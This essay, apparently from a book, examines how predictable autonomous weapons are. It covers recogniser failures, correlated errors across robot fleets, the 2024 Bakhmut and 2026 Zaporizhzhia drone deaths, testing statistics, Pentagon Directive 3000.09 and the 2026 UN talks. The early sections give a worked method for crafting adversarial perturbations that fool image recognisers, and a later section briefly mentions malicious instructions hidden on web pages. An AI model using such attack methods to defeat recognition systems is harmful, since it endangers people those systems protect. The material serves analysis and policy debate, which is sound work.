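In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a test of a robot that was supposed to detect people approaching it. US Marines spent several days walking around the robot while engineers improved its software, and then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled all the way, and another dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them because its engineers had trained it on people walking, though any human sentry would have noticed the two Marines giggling under the box.

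One might hope that a recogniser would at least return a low score for an unfamiliar scene, so that a rule such as "attack only above 95 per cent" would hold it back. The arithmetic inside a recogniser does not guarantee this. Suppose a very simple one has learned to identify tanks by the length of the tube on top, and computes the logarithm of the odds that a vehicle is a tank as

2 × (length in metres − 3)

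A tank with a five-metre gun scores 2 × 2 = 4, a probability of about 98 per cent. A lorry carrying a ten-metre tree trunk scores 2 × 7 = 14, or more than 99.999 per cent. The recogniser gives the lorry a higher probability of being a tank than it gives any real tank, because training associated greater length with tanks and the trunk is longer than any tank's gun. People usually become less sure as a scene gets stranger. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but that check also has to work on scenes that nobody thought of.

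Enemies can deliberately create misleading inputs. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a recogniser labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. They explained that many small changes add up to a large effect. Suppose a simplified recogniser measures the brightness of 40,000 dots in a photograph of a vehicle, on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each measurement by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and treats the total as the logarithm of the odds that the vehicle is a tank. For a certain truck, those odds are 1 to 10.

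An enemy who knows the weights brightens each dot by 0.007 where the weight is positive and darkens it by 0.007 where the weight is negative. Each change adds 0.00007 to the total, but 40,000 of them add 2.8, which multiplies the odds by about 16. The recogniser now gives the truck a 62 per cent chance of being a tank. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.014, so ordinary camera noise does not cause this error.

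A decoy has to look like a tank to fool a soldier, but a pattern that fools a recogniser may look like dirt, or like nothing at all, so a human supervisor watching the same video would have no reason to be suspicious. The enemy doesn't always need the recogniser's weights, because a pattern made to fool one recogniser often fools others trained on similar pictures. Fooling a recogniser is harder on a battlefield than in a laboratory, since distance, angle and mud all weaken the pattern, but it is not impossible. In 2017 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that a recogniser labelled a rifle from most angles.

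Machines that each work as intended can also produce absurd results when they interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by about 1.27, and the more expensive copy eventually reached $23.7 million. A book that started at $100 would reach that price in about 52 rounds.

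Both programs were repeatable, and either seller could have predicted how his own would respond to any given price, but the failure came from the way the two interacted. Two rival patrol robots could get into a similar loop if each set its readiness to fire by the other's. At ten adjustments a second, 52 rounds of adjustment would take about five seconds. Rival governments also get into spirals, but slowly enough for officials to talk to each other. Heyns had warned about this kind of encounter between robots. No army can test for it properly, because it would need a copy of the enemy's software.

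### A hundred robots and the same mistake

Soldiers in a company do not usually all make the same mistake at the same moment, but robots that share software might. Suppose 100 robots view each scene, and each robot misjudges 1 per cent of scenes. On average there is one error per scene whether or not the robots' errors are connected, but a connection can greatly change the spread around that average.

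Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a single robot it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the robots err independently, the variances add up, so the variance for all 100 is 0.99. If they share a flaw and always err together, the number of errors is 0 in 99 per cent of scenes and 100 in the rest. The variance is then

0.99 × (0 − 1)² + 0.01 × (100 − 1)² = 99

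which is a hundred times larger.

| | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per scene | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 99 |
| Scenes with no error | 37% | 99% |
| Scenes with ten or more errors | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |

Real fleets would fall between the two columns, because cameras and viewing angles differ from robot to robot. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two robots' errors, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the variance is 0.99 × (1 + 99*ρ*). Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a variance of 10.8, about eleven times the figure for independent errors.

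Which column is worse depends on the consequences of an error. On a tense border where a single wrong shot could start a war, shared software is much safer in any one scene, because the chance of at least one error is 1 per cent instead of 63. In a crowded market, shared software may be far worse. If one robot opens fire by mistake, it does terrible harm, but people can run, and the other 99 robots could in principle report it. If all 100 misjudge the crowd, people have nowhere to run and no robot would report the error.

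Cross-checking between robots fails for the same reason. If a robot may fire only when at least two out of three agree, independent errors would get through in about 3 scenes in 10,000, but errors from a shared flaw would get through in 1 scene in 100, the same rate as without a vote.

A hundred identical robots spread along a front would usually see different scenes, so they would err at different times. But many could err together when something changes for all of them at once, such as the first snow, a faulty software update or a new kind of camouflage. An army might record about one error a day for months and then dozens in a morning, and it could not have predicted the increase from its earlier records. An enemy who discovers that one robot ignores cardboard boxes would also know that the others do.

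Soldiers' errors are also connected, because soldiers share training and orders and because fear spreads among them. Treating their errors as independent makes soldiers look more reliable than they are. But armies have long experience of panic in a company, whereas a shared software flaw may become apparent only when it is too late to prevent the harm.

### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

There is little field experience with these weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armies have used drones that strike independently, but only in a few instances.

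In one of these, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024, autonomous drones killed people, probably for the first time. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and he said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

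That is a claim to a crude kind of foreseeability. If it is true, a commander can predict that whoever is in the area will die, but not who is there. This may be enough in a field that only enemy soldiers can reach, but it would not be in a village. The published figures, ten drones and at least two deaths, are also a weak test of the claim because they do not include how many people were in the field, how many survived, or whether several drones attacked the same man.

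The better-known case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the *New York Times* reported on 24 August. A drone with an experimental AI guidance system exploded near a petrol station, killing Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the *Times* report, which relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. These sources said human operators had chosen the target.

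Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who also draws on the *Times*, says the target was the station's propane tanks. The wreckage indicated that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Nvidia does not sell the minicomputer in Russia, but buyers can get it on resale markets, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tanks, scattering fragments over the area.

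It is fairly clear that the immediate cause of the explosion was the drone hitting a building. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software mistook three people for fuel tanks, which is the kind of error people usually fear. Why the drone hit the building is unknown, and drones with human pilots can also crash this way.

It is debatable whether this weapon was autonomous. If the operators marked those particular tanks on a map, people selected the target and the software only steered, so Ruberry's "fully autonomous" is an overstatement. If they told the software to look for propane tanks in the area, it made the final selection. Castellanos-Jankiewicz believes the software did make that selection, writing that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim".

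The operators could have foreseen the danger to civilians, even if nobody could have foreseen the collision. They sent an explosive drone to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. Even if the drone had flown perfectly, the fire might have killed the same three people, or more. A faultless commander would have called off the attack without knowing anything about the guidance software.

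### Finding where an error happened

To learn more from such a case, investigators would have to find out which part of the drone's work went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, proposes a way to do this for software assistants that browse the web or make purchases for a user. The method separates three kinds of cause: those in the system itself, such as its training data; those in its surroundings, such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page; and errors in how the agent handled its task. It sorts these errors by whether the agent went wrong in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

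The same functions can be applied to the drone, although the possible errors below are only hypotheses:

| Function | What may have gone wrong at Zaporizhzhia | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Glare or smoke hid the wall from the camera | Stored video |
| Understanding | The software saw the wall but misjudged its distance | Video together with the computed distances |
| Deciding | The software judged the distance correctly but chose too low a path | The planned route |
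| Acting | It chose a safe path, but wind or damage pushed the drone off it | Motor commands compared with the actual flight |

Each answer would call for a different repair and a different prediction. If glare hid the wall, similar drones will be most dangerous when they fly towards a low sun. If the planner routinely steered too close to corners, they will be dangerous near any tall building. If a gust caused the crash, it reveals little about the software. The same is true of a broken motor, which Turing would have called an error of functioning.

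Ezell and colleagues stress that investigators need logs of what the agent did, documents about the system and information about its tools. A drone that explodes destroys much of this, and the side that owns the software is unlikely to give the rest to its enemy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when jamming forces drones to fly without a radio link, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even afterwards. An army that wanted to learn from its own drones could have them transmit a short record just before impact, though jamming may block the transmission.

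A crew's testimony after an accident can be wrong, as it was when the airline pilots remembered a sign of fire that had never appeared. A log is not subject to errors of memory, but a log of 40,000 brightness values and the number 0.93 does not explain much, and a person can at least answer a follow-up question.

### What tests can establish

Peacetime tests are a better source of predictions than incidents because they happen before anyone is killed, but they need a great many scenes. If a weapon wrongly attacks in one scene out of 1,000, its chance of getting through *n* test scenes without an error is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 3,000. An army that wants to be 95 per cent confident of an error rate below one in 1,000 must therefore run about 3,000 different scenes without a failure. For one in a million, it must run about three million. Faults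 that rare can still matter, as the case of the Patriot batteries and the 41,000 friendly flights suggested.

Shared software makes robots easier to predict, because a test of one robot applies to every copy, while a test of one sergeant doesn't show how another will behave. The same correction can also be applied to every copy. Strictly speaking, though, the results hold only for the software that was tested, so testing has to start again after each update.

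The calculation also assumes that the test scenes resemble the war. Suppose 95 per cent of them are in clear weather, where the weapon errs 0.2 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent are in fog, where it errs 16 per cent of the time. The overall error rate in testing is about 1 per cent. If the army then sends the same weapon to a valley that is foggy on 60 per cent of days, the error rate there will be nearly 10 per cent because the weapon will encounter fog more often.

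Once testers know that fog matters, they can report the results for fog separately, but they cannot do this for every combination of conditions. Ten conditions, such as light, ground, distance and viewing angle, with five settings each, give almost ten million combinations. Simulators can test many of them cheaply, but a simulated world contains only what its programmers thought to include, and its fog reflects their assumptions about fog. Something that testers never varied may turn out to matter, as the deadline did for GPT-5.2 in Payne's nuclear games.

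The average is even less informative when an enemy is trying to make the weapon fail. A weapon that fails on only one picture in 10,000 has a low error rate, but an enemy who finds that picture can paint it on every truck. Testers can try to find it first by attacking their own machine, as the marines did with the robot. The number of failed attacks is some evidence of how well the machine resists attack, but it is not an error rate, because the next attacker may be more inventive.

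Testing is still useful despite these difficulties, which also affect tests of aircraft and medicines. Soldiers go to war after facing far fewer than 3,000 realistic scenes, but short tests are acceptable for them because we know what people are generally like. We lack that knowledge about the machine. An army can partly make up for this by narrowing the task. A gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a ship at sea faces fewer kinds of scene than a drone over a town, so the same number of tests covers a larger share of them.

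### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, relies heavily on testing. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text does not ban autonomous weapons, and contrary to a common belief it does not require a person to approve each target. Its main requirements are these:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
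- Developers must verify the hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from an operator.
- After later changes, testers must check that the safety features still work.
- Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces use them.

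Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

The limits on time and area do the most to make a weapon's behaviour foreseeable. They restrict the number of scenes its recogniser will encounter, though they don't improve the recogniser itself. A commander who knows that a drone will search one valley for twenty minutes can find out what is there. The directive's testing rules, which concern reliability, are vaguer. They call for developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures but don't specify an acceptable number of failures.

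These rules may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a *Washington Post* investigation. The government had published no new version by late September, when the 90 days had ended or nearly ended.

### What states decided in Geneva

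Diplomats spent much of 2026 arguing over whether an international text should mention predictability. In January, some participants in the UN expert group complained that the latest draft omitted wording on predictability, traceability and reliability that they had already agreed to, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1*. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems.

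The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a draft that had restored the language by July, covering all three senses of the word except strict repeatability. The draft required foreseeability by prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also called for tests in realistic and varied surroundings, and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", without specifying how much is adequate.

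The ICRC also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These rules would have made the weapons' effects easier to predict without improving their software. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but by the time the weapon strikes, the troops may have got off and schoolchildren may have got on. A tank is less likely to become a civilian object, so a commander's judgment at launch stays valid for longer.

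On the last day of the group's final session, in September, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed. 谭 relays this from the *Post*, which cites documents and three people familiar with the talks. The deleted passages included requirements that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Several of the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The UN's cameras were off and outside observers had left. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

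Supporters of a treaty still thought the remaining text was usable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Castellanos-Jankiewicz found a gap that would have remained even if the deleted words had been restored. The report deals with human control before and during an attack, but once jamming cuts the link to a drone, only what people did before launch can count as human control.

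The decision fell to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, the text on the screen at about two o'clock on the final morning still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text no longer contained either.

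The states adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. It leaves open what the instrument will contain and whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, while an Associated Press report carried by ABC News says advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty.

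The deletions did not make unpredictable weapons lawful. The ICRC had described the July provisions as putting into practice an existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. That prohibition still binds a commander who cannot anticipate where a weapon's effects will fall. But the law does not specify how many test scenes, or what weather conditions, are needed to predict those effects.
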